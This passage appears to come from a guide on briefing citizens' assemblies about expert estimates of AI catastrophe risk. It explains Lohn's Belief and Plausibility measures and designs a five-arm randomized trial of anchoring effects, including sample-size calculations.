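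Leaving out figures also favours whichever one members have already heard. A briefing without numbers would leave Hubinger's "more than 10%" unchallenged and would not explain who gave it or how others disagree. For an assembly held now, quoting several figures with their methods seems better than quoting none. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that no recommendation should depend on the exact value.

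### Belief and plausibility

A third position is to keep asking experts for numbers but to ask for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. He then asks three questions about the next roll:

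- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only the two blank sides rule it out, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
- How probable is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable guess is 1/3.

The difference between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If you had seen all six, the three answers would be the same.

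To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to 1. Then:

Belief = certainty that it will happen

Plausibility = 1 − certainty that it won't

probability = certainty that it will ÷ (certainty that it will + certainty that it won't)

His invented examples show how much a probability can hide:

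| Expert | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, sure of the odds | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Worried, mostly ignorant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

Both worried experts would say "25%", though one claims to know the odds and the second claims to know almost nothing. The second expert's probability is 250 times the sceptic's, yet these two see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. A citizen who knew this would have a better idea of what to ask the experts.

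Lohn reports no test of these measures on laypeople and says he has not yet seen them explored for AI risk. They might well make anchoring worse. An expert who is 99.8% ignorant produces a Plausibility of 99.85%. Members who read that number could raise their estimates sharply, even though it mostly reflects what the expert doesn't know. Lohn expects some "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks they may lead to stronger policies.

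Combining experts' figures gives the briefing writer another choice to make. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are simply ignorant about the rest, the combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results.

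He suggests that anyone who asks an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Witnesses can answer both questions in words, so an assembly could adopt them without printing any new numbers. The answers would give members reasons for and against expecting the catastrophe.

### A trial with different figures and orders

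An organiser could extend the earlier idea of giving small groups different figures in otherwise identical briefings, and also test the order of the figures and the effect of quoting none. The two figures should answer the same question, which the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25% do not. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 offers a better pair in its final medians for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which were 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. The briefing could truthfully describe either as the median of 11 people who had spent weeks on the question, so the sources would sound the same. The organiser would then draw lots to assign each group to one of five versions, which statisticians call arms:

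| Arm | Figures in the briefing |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.12%, then 20% |
| 5 | 20%, then 0.12% |

Comparing arms 2 and 3 would show the effect of the choice of figure, and comparing arms 4 and 5 would show the effect of order. Comparing arm 1 with the others would show the effect of leaving numbers out of a briefing.

Members would give a probability for that same outcome, a verbal rating and a provisional vote, both before and after their group's discussion. Groups would have to stay apart until the second set of answers was in, because a figure mentioned in conversation would soon reach the other arms. Before the final vote, everyone would see both figures and learn who gave them. Both figures are real, so the study would not require lying to members.

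The number of people depends on how small an effect the organiser wants to detect. Researchers measure effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. In the earlier example of ten people with estimates from 1% to 75%, the standard deviation is about 24 percentage points, so an effect of 0.4 would be a difference of nearly ten points between two arms. That is also the corrected average effect of quoting one figure instead of none in the legal experiments. The usual formula is:

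people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference if the figures made none. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, at 80%.

The formula assumes that people answer independently, but members of a group influence one another. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. At 0 the members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all give the same answer. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the number of people has to rise by this factor:

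1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

Multiplying 98 by 1.45 gives 142 people, so each arm needs 15 groups of ten. All five arms need 75 groups, or 750 people.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and discussion may well make answers within a group more alike than that. At 0.1, each arm would need 19 groups. Answers given before the discussion should be nearly independent, so the trial would be most sensitive at that point. Smaller groups also help. With five members per group and a correlation of 0.05, each arm would need 24 groups, or 120 people.

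Order probably has a smaller effect than the choice of figure. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require 392 independent people per arm, or 57 groups of ten. Few assemblies are big enough on their own even for the comparison between arms 2 and 3, which requires 300 people. Several assemblies could run the same protocol and pool their results, or researchers could recruit groups just for the trial.

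Testing a remedy takes far more people than showing that a figure has an effect. Suppose that seeing a high figure instead of a low one moves estimates by 0.4 standard deviations, and that asking people for reasons halves this effect. A study would need four arms, with each figure shown both with and without the request for reasons, and would have to detect a 0.2 standard deviation difference between the two effects. That takes 784 people per arm if they answer independently. If they deliberate in groups of ten, it takes 114 groups per arm, or more than 4,500 people in all. It would be cheaper to test remedies online first, on people who answer alone, and bring only the most promising one to an assembly.
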